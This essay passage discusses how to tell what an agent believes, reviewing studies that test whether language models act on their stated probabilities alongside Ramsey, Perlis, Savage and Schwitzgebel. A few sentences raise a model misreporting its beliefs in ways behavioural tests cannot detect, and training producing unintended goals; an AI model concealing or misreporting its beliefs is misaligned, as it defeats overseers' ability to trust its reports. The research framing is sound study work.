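In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder turned the explanation criterion into a test. They asked a model many different questions about the same uncertain fact. If the model has a degree of belief about that fact, one number should be enough to predict all of its answers.

They used three subjects, with 500 cases in each.

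| Subject | One case | What is uncertain | Basic decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A patient from a US national health survey | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to recommend screening |
| Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles | Part of a game, as one player saw it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | Two versions of a survey experiment | Whether the average result is higher in version A | Such as which version to study further |

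For each case they asked the model for 16 outputs. Three were judgements of probability, given as a number, a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. One was the basic decision, and the other twelve were decisions with stated conditions, which expressed four thresholds in three ways each. For example, a threshold of 20% could be expressed as an instruction to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%, as a statement that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or as a bet that gains four points if the patient is sick and loses one otherwise.

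All three should lead to the same choice. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses one has an expected gain of rz − (1 − z), where z is the probability of disease. This is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). The researchers used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They treated z as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that a statistician can infer from its effects. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief in one case. Given z, the sixteen outputs are independent, so z must account for everything that the answers have in common. When the model states a probability, the statement varies around z. For a yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes is given by

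logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ above 0.

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The values of αⱼ and βⱼ depend on the question but not on the case. Together they determine the threshold, the value of z at which a yes is as likely as a no, and βⱼ determines how sharply the chance of a yes changes there. Suppose the threshold is 25%. If βⱼ is 2, the chance of a yes is 10% when z is 10% and 90% when z is 50%. If βⱼ is 0.5, these chances are 37% and 63%, so knowing the belief helps an observer much less in predicting the decision.

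The formula must be simple for the test to work, because with a complicated enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would not be evidence of belief. Here a higher z always makes a yes more likely, as it should if z is a belief and the model prefers yes when the fact is true. The researchers also tried a more flexible formula and a version with two hidden numbers, and neither predicted noticeably better.

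They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and predicted the thirteen decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the judgements. One score was concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly identified which of two cases would get the higher answer; guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow z, but only loosely, whereas the strong models came close to switching at a definite threshold.

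An observer who really understands a system should also be able to predict it in unfamiliar situations. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted the formula on two of the three ways of putting the decision and tested it on the third. They also fitted it on two subjects and tested it on the remaining one, and then combined the two tests. For these predictions they used the threshold stated in the question, τⱼ, and one α and β for all the questions:

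logit Pr(yes) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)].

The predictions remained highly accurate for the best models but became much worse for the weaker ones. The predictions for Werewolf were less accurate when the researchers inferred z only from the probability judgements.

The researchers also checked whether the models used information that z left out. If a model's screening decisions identified the sick patients better than z did, the model would have to be using information that its ascribed belief didn't include. For the most capable models, this leftover information was small, below 5% on the researchers' scale.

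### Stated probabilities, framing and reasoning

An observer rarely has sixteen answers to work with, but for the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, counting from the level of chance. If the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86. It was a much poorer guide for weaker models. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore an easy way to apply the explanation criterion, at least where the model has no reason to mislead.

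Weaker models also showed framing effects, meaning that they chose differently when the same decision was worded differently. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models compared in detail, largely lacked these effects. Smolin and Wilder allow that framing effects may be rational, since reluctance to bet could be ordinary caution about risk.

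They also suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief of a sort. A model that calls an event 60% likely and then refuses to bet on it at two to one seems to contradict itself. But if its refusals vary systematically with its stated probabilities across hundreds of cases, both may depend on the same internal estimate, which the model converts into stated probabilities and bets on different scales. An observer could still use that estimate to predict the model's behaviour. It is reasonable to treat the model as less than fully rational here, because the observer measures its departure from the ideal instead of inventing one to defend the claim that it has beliefs.

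The last experiment measured how much a model's degree of belief changes as it reasons. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every subject, without having to give a probability. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and subject. Typically, about half of the variation between answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies of a model can therefore read the same patient's details and reach different degrees of belief because their reasoning happened to differ.

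In a larger version with all sixteen outputs, answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. But answers that followed the same reasoning predicted each other better, sometimes much better. This would fit Goldstein's view, given in a comment on the blog pauldfr, that each conversation with a model is an agent with its own beliefs.

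### What a sceptic can still deny

A short program could pass this test. Suppose it calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and medical history, reports the figure when asked, and compares it with whatever threshold the question implies. Anyone who knew that figure could predict all its outputs perfectly. Searle would say that the researchers had found a more elaborate thermostat. A defender of the test can answer that no such calculator also plays Werewolf and forecasts experiments, and that this breadth is what Dennett meant by predicting behaviour in great quantity. But those three subjects still cover only a small part of behaviour.

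The outputs are also narrower than the word "decision" suggests. Each was a written answer to a question about one case, and no patient missed a screening because of it. The evidence is therefore closer to assent, tested in sixteen ways, than to what a system does when working on its own. Smolin and Wilder say that the next step is to go beyond single decisions. In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the question also included the goal. That made it possible to isolate the model's beliefs, but someone observing an agent at work usually has to infer its goals as well, and one action can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals.

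A sceptic may also want to see something inside the model that corresponds to z, as the representationalist wanted to look inside Rudolfo's head. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods for finding belief-like states inside networks are too fragile, and that researchers should first ground them in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder claim, more mildly, that a behavioural test lets researchers say precisely what they want the internal mechanism to explain.

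## Belief as what a system relies on when it acts

Friedman and Duede want researchers to start from behaviour, and what a system does when something depends on its action seems to matter most. Under the action criterion, A believes φ if A relies on φ when it acts. A driver who turns onto the road to the bridge relies on the bridge being open, whatever she would say if asked. The criterion works for animals and machines that can't speak. Its main difficulty is that actions depend on desires as well as beliefs, so an observer has to infer both from a single action.

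### The chicken and the mirage

In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that we can say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. The chicken's behaviour is related to poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. More generally, Ramsey suggested, one might call any actions a belief that p if they are useful when p is true and not otherwise, and the belief is then true if the actions are useful.

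Ramsey's formula often gives a belief the wrong content. Parikh thought we should credit the chicken only with the belief that eating these caterpillars has bad consequences, not with a belief about poison. Similarly, the delivery planner's route over the bridge is useful only if the bridge is open, the approach road hasn't flooded and the customer hasn't moved away. By the formula, the route amounts to a belief in all three, though the planner may contain nothing about floods or customers moving house.

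Ramsey didn't develop the chicken example much, because he preferred to discuss beliefs that people express in words. But he thought those beliefs also matter mainly for their causes and effects. He added that no single action always follows from believing p, and that the belief may lead to none until particular circumstances arise.

The example of the thirsty dog running towards a mirage comes from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus. A man runs beside the dog, and both seem to believe, falsely, that there is water ahead. Marcus held that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires, needs and circumstances. The man may also shout "Water!", but on her view the shout is also behaviour and counts no more than the running does.

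The man may believe more than the dog does, for instance that this is the oasis on his map. His running doesn't show that, so the observer would need other evidence, such as seeing him check his compass on the way.

Plans reveal beliefs too. Parikh cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote that for any plan there is some conceivable course of events in which it would work. Someone who adopts a plan presumably believes the world is roughly like that. Parikh thought Hayek's claim too generous, because a person can plan to make money by buying high and selling low, and no course of events would make that work. People can still act on such plans, so the beliefs an observer infers from their actions needn't be coherent.

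### Perlis's use-beliefs

Ramsey's formula defines belief only by what the believer does. Perlis was interested in programs that reason, and in 1986 he defined belief by its role in reasoning: an agent "use-believes" a statement if it is willing to use the statement as a step in reasoning towards a plan of action. A route-finder that never checks whether roads are open doesn't use "the bridge is open" as a step in its reasoning, so it doesn't use-believe that statement, although it would believe it by Ramsey's formula.

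Perlis admitted that words such as "willing" and "plan" needed definitions he couldn't supply, so he relied on examples. In one, he thinks it very likely that his car is still where he parked it. If he simply sets off for the car, he believes it is there, even if he would admit he isn't certain. If he first checks whether a bus will pass in case the car is gone, he doesn't believe it is there, though he may believe it is probably there.

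For example, suppose he puts the chance that the car is missing at 1%, and checking the bus takes a minute. On an ordinary day, he would lose an extra 30 minutes if he found the car gone without having checked, so checking saves 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 minutes on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If he has a plane to catch and missing it would be as bad as losing 500 minutes, checking saves the equivalent of 5 minutes on average, so he should check. His evidence about the car is the same on both days, but by Perlis's definition he believes on the ordinary day that the car is there and doesn't believe it on the day of the flight.

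Perlis accepted this, and said that whether a statement is a use-belief may depend on the context. Bratman would instead say that on the second day Perlis has the belief but doesn't yet accept it, like Bratman's climber at the foot of the ladder. Use-belief seems closer to what Bratman called acceptance, so it is more useful to an engineer who needs to know what a program will take for granted than to someone who wants to know what the program regards as true.

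### The smoker and her niece

Perlis took a harder case from his colleague Michael Miller. We want to say that a woman believes smoking is bad for her health, but she doesn't quit. Newell's principle of rationality predicts that someone who wants to be healthy, and knows that quitting would help, will quit. An observer could therefore conclude that the woman doesn't really believe smoking is dangerous.

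Perlis thought that the woman who keeps smoking does believe, in a qualified sense, that smoking is dangerous. She can reason from the danger, and even conclude that she ought to stop, without acting on that conclusion. To test the belief, an observer has to find or imagine a neutral situation in which, other things being equal, only that belief influences what she does. Suppose her 12-year-old niece wants to start smoking. The woman cares very much about the niece's health, lives thousands of miles away, and would get no comfort from having another smoker in the family. If she believes that smoking is dangerous, she will try to talk the niece out of it.

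The "other things being equal" condition works like a control in an experiment. An observer can infer little from the woman's own smoking, because her craving would keep her smoking whether or not she had the belief. In the niece's case, the craving is not a factor, and the woman's desire for her niece to be healthy leads to different actions depending on what the woman believes.

Perlis's list of conditions ends with "and so on", and he admitted that this was the difficulty. Perhaps the woman says nothing because she doesn't want to quarrel with her sister, or because she thinks the girl won't listen. To complete the list, the observer would need to know the woman's other beliefs and desires, which are the sort of thing the observer was trying to find out. Perlis therefore offered the definition as suggestive, not definitive. An anonymous referee proposed a version that mentions desire explicitly: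 A believes p if, whenever A desires e, A is disposed to act in a way that would produce e given that p is true. Perlis thought this was in the right spirit but still needed the condition about other things being equal.

We can test the planner the same way with a job in which the closure matters for a different reason. Suppose the company also asks it to schedule a repair crew that can work on the bridge only when there is no traffic. If the planner sends the crew on a Sunday because the bridge is closed then, it relies on the closure for that job, even though it ignored the closure when planning the delivery.

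### Reading a degree of belief from bets

Perlis's definition makes belief all-or-nothing. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey had already looked for a way to measure degrees of belief, starting from the old method of offering someone bets.

Suppose a bet gains r points if an event occurs and loses 1 point otherwise. As with the bets on kidney disease, someone who maximises her expected points should accept it only if her degree of belief p that the event will occur is above 1/(r + 1). Accepting therefore shows that p is at least that high, and refusing shows that p is no higher. Each bet gives only a bound, so an observer needs several to narrow the range for p. Here a driver decides which bets to take on the bridge being open, at the same four odds that *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* used.

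| Gain if the bridge is open | Loss if it is closed | Driver's choice | Her degree of belief that it is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | Accepts | At least 5% |
| 9 | 1 | Accepts | At least 10% |
| 4 | 1 | Accepts | At least 20% |
| 2 | 1 | Refuses | At most 33.3% |

Her degree of belief is between 20% and 33.3%, and bets with r between 2 and 4 would narrow this further.

The calculation goes wrong if she doesn't maximise expected points. Suppose she has only $100, each doubling of her money is worth the same to her, and someone offers her a bet at two-to-one odds that gains $180 or loses $90. Losing would leave her with $10, so she should refuse unless p is above about 69%. If she thought the event 60% likely and refused, an observer who assumed that she maximises expected money would wrongly conclude that p is at most 33.3%.

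Ramsey knew that money is worth less to people who have more of it. He also pointed out that some people like or dislike betting for its own sake, and that the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. But he thought people bet all the time in a broader sense, as when someone who walks to the station bets that a train will run.

Ramsey gave the example of a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road but sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. How far he will walk to ask depends on how sure he is. If the wrong road would cost him 40 minutes and he will walk for at most 10 minutes to ask, he puts his chance of being wrong at 10/40, or 25%, so he is 75% sure of the road. An observer can work this out without offering him a bet, but has to know how much he minds walking and how much he minds being late.

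### One action, many combinations of belief and desire

One action reveals little about what a person believes, because people with different beliefs can act the same way. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1, in units of how much a person minds things. Anna thinks the chance of rain is 0.2, but getting wet would be a loss of 10 for her because she is wearing a silk dress. Her expected loss without the umbrella is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 1, so she takes it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, but getting wet would be a loss of only 2 for him. His expected loss without an umbrella is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so he takes his too.

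The observer could make umbrellas more of a nuisance until Anna and Ben each left theirs at home. Ben would stop carrying his when the nuisance reached 1.6, and Anna would stop at 2. These thresholds give only the product of each person's probability of rain and their loss from getting wet. Clara, who thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and would lose 4 by getting wet, would also stop at 2, so the observer could not tell her from Anna by changing how much of a nuisance umbrellas are.

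Ramsey's example of the chicken has the same problem, because whether an action is useful depends on what the chicken wants. A chicken that wanted to be ill would leave a caterpillar alone only if it thought the caterpillar harmless.

### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed that a rich enough set of choices can separate belief from desire. An observer can do this by offering the same prize on different events. Suppose Anna can choose to win £10 if it rains tomorrow, or £10 if a ticket drawn from a drum of 100 has a number from 1 to 30. The prize is the same, so her choice depends only on which event she thinks is more likely. If the observer varies the number of winning tickets, Anna will be indifferent between the two bets when there are 20, and Ben when there are 80. This reveals how likely each thinks rain is, and their choices about umbrellas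 then reveal how much they mind getting wet.

Savage turned this into a general theorem. He represented an act as a rule that gives an outcome for each state the world might be in, and took an agent's preferences among all such acts as the data. If these preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, and one utility function u apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act f with the highest value of

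Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s and f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. An observer who knew all the preferences could therefore recover both the beliefs and the desires.

The axioms require a lot of the agent. The main ones are these:

- It can rank any two acts, however strange, and its rankings never go round in a circle.
- When two acts have the same outcome in some states, that outcome makes no difference to which act it prefers.
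- An outcome is worth the same to it in every state.
- Which of two events it would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.

People often break the second of these rules. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse, so no probability function fits both.

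The third rule separates belief from desire, but an observer can't take it for granted. Suppose Anna thinks rain 20% likely, and £10 is worth four times as much to her when it rains because she then needs a taxi. She would be indifferent between the two bets at 50 winning tickets, so an observer who relied on the rule would wrongly conclude that she thinks rain 50% likely. If the value of a prize can vary with the weather, the observer again knows only the product of probability and value.

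Parikh noted that agents who are rational in Savage's sense are not very common. He kept the idea that beliefs and preferences together govern choices, but gave up what he called the theory's "inappropriate precision." Wilder mentions related results in machine learning, according to which agents that do well enough across many environments and goals must internally track certain features of their surroundings. Those results also apply only to agents good at getting what they want.

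### Agents that are not rational

If an agent may be irrational, an observer has to infer how it turns its beliefs and desires into actions, as well as the beliefs and desires themselves. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe an agent's behaviour as the result of applying a planner (any procedure for choosing actions) to a reward function (what the agent wants). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays well could make the same moves as one who wants to lose and always picks the move that serves this aim worst, so watching more games won't tell them apart.

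Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't, in general, rule out the second story by preferring simpler explanations. Reversing both the player's goal and her way of pursuing it adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Another very simple story is that she wants only to make exactly the moves she makes. Some absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest one, and the true explanation may well be more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer has to add assumptions about the agent that no amount of behaviour can supply.

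The theorem is about desires, but it also creates a problem for the action criterion. An agent's beliefs help determine how it pursues its goals, so they are part of the planner in this sense, and an observer who can't determine the reward from behaviour can't determine the planner either. In practice, the observer usually knows something about the agent's goals from other sources. She knows that thirsty dogs want water, for example, and that a company chooses the goal of its navigation software. She knows less about a language model's goals, because training doesn't always produce the ones its developers intended. Recent studies have tried telling a model what to aim for, using tests that don't depend on its aims, and inferring its aims from its behaviour.

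### Betting against a stated belief

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told them what to aim for. They used 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's degree of belief in two ways. They asked for a probability, and they also asked for a one-letter answer, T or F, and compared the probabilities the network assigned to the two letters.

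Then they asked the model to bet. They gave it $100, stated the market's probability for the event, and told it to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money. The logarithm suits someone who values each doubling equally. If the market's probability is m and the model's is a higher p, a model maximising the expected logarithm should stake the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on the event. In the researchers' example, the market's probability that a leading AI company would have revenue of $100 billion in 2027 was 45.4%. A model that put it at 55.4% should bet 0.1/0.546 of its money, or about $18.30.

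The models often failed even to pick the right side. A model should bet on whichever side it says is more likely than the market price implies, but no model did so more than 79% of the time under any version of the test. The GPT models chose the wrong side more than half the time. When the researchers told the models to maximise the logarithm, most of them bet amounts further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

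Most of the models could do the task in a simpler setting. When the market gave a fair coin a 25% or 75% chance of landing heads, every model except Gemma 2 9B bet on the right side, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also bet exactly the right amounts. (A worked example in the coin-toss prompt wrongly gave the best bet on "No" as $13.30 instead of $40, but this affects only the size of a bet.) On the Metaculus questions, each model tended to choose the same side whether it was maximising money or the logarithm of money, so something fairly stable other than the stated probability guided the bets.

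The model could have bet on a different belief from the one it reported earlier. When betting, it was told to form its own estimate after reading the market's figure, and it was allowed to reason first. Pal and colleagues compared the bet with the model's earlier estimate, made without that figure. Moving part of the way towards the market wouldn't change which side the model bet on, since a drop from 60% to 50% would still leave it above 45.4%. But a fresh estimate of 40% would reverse the bet, and we have seen that the same model can reach quite different probabilities when it reasons about a case twice.

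It is also unclear what the models read. The paper's main text reports that the prompt called the market fair and free of arbitrage, but the prompts it prints call the market inefficient. A model that took the market to be fair would have no reason to prefer either side.

In another test, the researchers challenged a model's answers and recorded whether it kept them. A model that acts on its confidence should keep the answers it is surer of more often. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means it does this perfectly, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when the researchers read its confidence from the T and F probabilities, which means it gave up answers more readily when it seemed surer of them.

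### Testing a belief without knowing the goal

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided assuming any particular goal. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Asking a person for a probability can affect what they do next, but a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the other.

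The researchers then asked whether any near-rational agent could hold the stated probability as its belief and still make these decisions. By a near-rational agent they meant one that chooses the probabilities qₐ of its possible actions a so as to maximise

Σ qₐ · EUₐ − C(q).

Here EUₐ is the expected utility of action a, and C(q) is a penalty that depends on the whole set of probabilities. Depending on the choice of C, the agent might usually take the best action but sometimes a slightly worse one, or it might stay close to a habit. The utilities can be anything, provided that they depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition. Without that restriction, every behaviour would pass, because an observer could say that the agent simply likes whatever it did for each patient.

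Two testable conditions follow. One is sufficiency, which Smolin and Wilder also checked. Once we know the stated probability, also knowing the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 50, of whom 25 are ill, and clears the other 50, of whom 5 are ill. Sufficiency fails here because the diagnosed patients are more often ill than the cleared ones, although the model gave them all the same probability.

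The other condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. The observer doesn't need to know which actions these are, because the model fails only if no assignment of values to the actions would make the shifts fit this pattern. Yamin and colleagues proved that these two conditions are all that anyone can test with this kind of data. If both hold, some agent of roughly this kind who really had the stated belief would produce the same data.

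They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, they predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, but by about 15% for Llama. Nine combinations clearly satisfied monotonicity, six were consistent with a weaker form of it, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

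Yamin and colleagues say that an agent that fails the sufficiency test must "know more than they say". An agent can fail without concealing anything, though. A model that rounded its probabilities to the nearest 10% would fail if its decisions depended on the unrounded figure. So would one whose stated probabilities varied a little from one conversation to the next. The researchers also point out that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs without the tests detecting it, so passing wouldn't prove sincerity.

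They also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability a model gives that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning each possible result of a further test, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is. The models' probabilities were often far from this average, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated beliefs weren't necessarily the most consistent, so an agent can act on a probability without having worked it out properly.

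### Moves in a maze

In the studies of betting and diagnosis, the models acted by answering a question about one case. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had a model move through a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. At each step the model saw the whole maze, reasoned, and chose to go left, right, up or down.

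The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by training probes, small classifiers that used its internal activations to predict its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred its desires from its moves by inverse reinforcement learning, a method of searching for the values that make the observed actions most probable.

They then calculated the expected regret of each move, which is the value it loses on average compared with the best move in each state the model might be in. Regret splits into two parts, and the arithmetic is easier to follow with a delivery van than with the maze. Suppose the bridge is worth 10 to the planner if it is open and 0 if it is closed, the long road is worth 7 either way, and the planner gives a probability of 0.6 to the bridge being open. The bridge has an expected value of 6 and the long road 7. If the planner could find out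 whether the bridge was open before choosing, it would take the bridge when it was open and the long road otherwise, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8.

If the planner takes the bridge, its expected regret is 8.8 − 6 = 2.8. Of this, 7 − 6 = 1 is the belief–action gap, the loss from not choosing the best action given what it believes. The other 8.8 − 7 = 1.8 is the value of information, the loss from not knowing whether the bridge is open. Only the first part counts against the claim that the planner acts on its belief. In general, regret Δ is the sum of the gap R and the value of information I:

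- R = (expected value of the best single action) − (expected value of the action taken)
- I = (expected value of choosing with full knowledge of the state) − (expected value of the best single action)

The researchers compared the moves the model made when forced to choose before reasoning with the moves it made after reasoning. The last two columns cover only positions that the probes hadn't seen in training.

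| | All 3,194 decisions, before reasoning | After | 762 decisions in new positions, before reasoning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the gap fell by about two fifths and the value of information rose. The probes also became worse at reading the model's position, with their accuracy in new positions falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. So reasoning seems to have brought the moves closer to what the model believed and wanted without giving it a more accurate idea of where it was.

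These figures depend on the inferred desires, which are the weakest part of the measurement. The fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. An observer who has misjudged what the model wants will find a gap even if the model acts perfectly on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be in quite the same units.

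Other evidence in the study needs no estimate of the model's desires beyond the goal of the game. In three cases the model tried to walk into a wall, yet when the researchers asked it about the same position, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This is a real example of the delivery planner's behaviour. But the researchers asked the questions in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only because they asked, as the slave boy does in the *Meno*.

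The team also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. On average, it changed its preferred move six times before settling on one, typically about halfway through. For 682 of these changes, the team also had the model's answers to six questions about the nearby walls, the key and the door. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of the 682. Most changes of plan therefore didn't come from a change of mind about those facts, though they may have come from beliefs the questions didn't cover, such as which path was shorter.

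The model did rely on its own written reasoning. When the researchers inserted the claim that its second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7. It switched 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 0.95 or more. Inserting a neutral sentence changed the choice in under 10% of cases.

### Why the results differ

Pal and colleagues concluded that models often don't act on their beliefs, while Yamin and colleagues found that the strongest models come close to doing so. Some of this disagreement comes from the models tested, since GPT-5 is considerably more capable than GPT-4o. The two studies also used different methods for every part of the measurement.

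| | Belief | Desire | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | A probability from before the model saw the market's figure | The prompt states it | A bet on a future event |
| Yamin and colleagues | A probability from a separate conversation | Any values for the action and the patient's condition | A diagnosis, or a decision to defer |
| Okcu and colleagues | What probes read from the activations | Values that best fit the model's moves | A step in a maze |

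Whether a system seems to act on its stated beliefs can depend solely on how the observer treats its desires. Imagine a model that states a probability p but always acts as if the probability were p², so that when it states 60%, it acts as if the figure were 36%. If the market gives an event 45.4%, the model should bet on the event but bets against it, and Pal and colleagues would count this as an action that contradicts a belief. Yet the model would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its decisions depend only on the stated probability and shift steadily as that number rises. They would allow that the model might simply give more weight to avoiding false alarms than to avoiding missed cases. A difference in desires can explain the mismatch when the goal is open, but when the prompt fixes the goal, the observer has to blame the belief or the reasoning.

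Okcu and colleagues used probes to measure belief from inside the model, so the gap they found between belief and action is hard to compare with the others. In a check on 15 positions, the model correctly answered every question about which neighbouring cells were walls, while the probes read the same facts correctly between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. A gap between the probes' reading and the model's next move therefore isn't necessarily a gap between what the model would state and what it does.

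The maze is still the closest of these tests to an agent at work. An agent that spends a day on a software project takes many small steps, and few of them have payoffs that anyone has written down, so an observer would have to infer both what it wants and what it believes at each step. Okcu and colleagues had to infer both in a maze with 142 possible states, four moves and a known goal, and their account of the model's desires still predicted fewer than half of its moves.

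## When the criteria give different answers

The delivery planner answered that the bridge was closed and then routed a van across it. When people's words and actions conflict like this, the cause is often simple, such as lying or forgetting. Philosophers have argued most about two human cases that don't seem to have such a simple cause.

### Juliet and the glass walkway

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has read the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equal intelligence convincing, and argues for it sincerely. But on the first day of term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. When one of them makes a good point, it surprises her more than the same point from a white student would, and this bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee,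 she needs more evidence to judge a black applicant capable than she would for a white one. She may know all this and try to correct for it, but she can't watch every reaction, and her efforts sometimes turn into condescension.

In 2007 a glass-floored walkway opened at the Grand Canyon, 4,000 feet up and extending 70 feet from the rim. A reporter saw one visitor clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, too frightened to move to the transparent middle. The philosopher Tamar Gendler argues in *Alief and Belief* (2007) that people who walk onto the glass must believe it will hold, since nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. Yet many of them tremble. A more timid visitor might say just as sincerely that the floor is safe but be unable to step onto it at all.

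The assertion and assent criteria imply that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent and that the visitor believes the floor is safe. The action criterion seems to give the opposite answer in both cases.

### Siding with judgement or with action

Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman side with considered judgement. Applied to Juliet, their argument is roughly this:

1. Belief is the state that changes in response to evidence and argument.
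2. Juliet's judgement that the races are equal came from evidence, and contrary evidence would change it.
3. Her biased reactions don't change when she reads the evidence against them.
4. So she believes that the races are equal, and her reactions come from something other than belief.

Schwitzgebel doubts both the second premise and the third. Habits do respond to evidence. For example, someone who starts parking in a new place may turn the right way out of the office the same day, without thinking about it. He also cites a 2009 study reporting that implicit prejudice against black people fell sharply among people with long exposure to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Juliet's considered judgement, by contrast, is tied to her politics, and she might be very slow to give it up if the evidence changed.

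Another argument for siding with judgement is that beliefs are intelligent states, and only conscious or verbal thought seems sophisticated enough to count as intelligent. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, finds this argument tempting at first but rejects the view it supports. Schwitzgebel's examples suggest that responses can be intelligent without being thought out first. A logic teacher can spot a fallacy in a student's homework at a glance, and a witty reply can surprise the person who makes it.

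David Hunter sides with action:

1. To believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would further one's plans if it were true.
2. In class, on committees and in shops, Juliet acts and reacts in ways that would suit her plans if black people were less intelligent.
3. So she believes that they are, although she judges this belief to be false.

Hunter calls such a belief alienated. He thinks people can reject their own beliefs, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and reject that desire. Juliet's students can learn from his verdict what they most want to know about her. But the second premise leaves out much of what she does, since arguing for equality and objecting to a racist remark are also actions. Anyone who rejects a belief as false is already, in one important way, not treating the world as if that belief were true.

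The walkway case is also hard for the action view to explain, because the frightened visitor clutches the guard's arm while standing on the glass. If we have to choose, standing on the glass is better evidence of what she believes, because her life depends on the glass holding.

### In between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel himself thinks that Juliet's case has no yes-or-no answer:

1. To believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions, such as to say it, to reason from it, to act on it and to feel surprise if it turns out false.
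2. A person can have only part of this cluster, and no sharp line separates enough of it from too little.
3. Juliet has a large part of the cluster that goes with believing in equality, and lacks another large part.
4. So it isn't quite right to say that she believes in equality, or that she doesn't.

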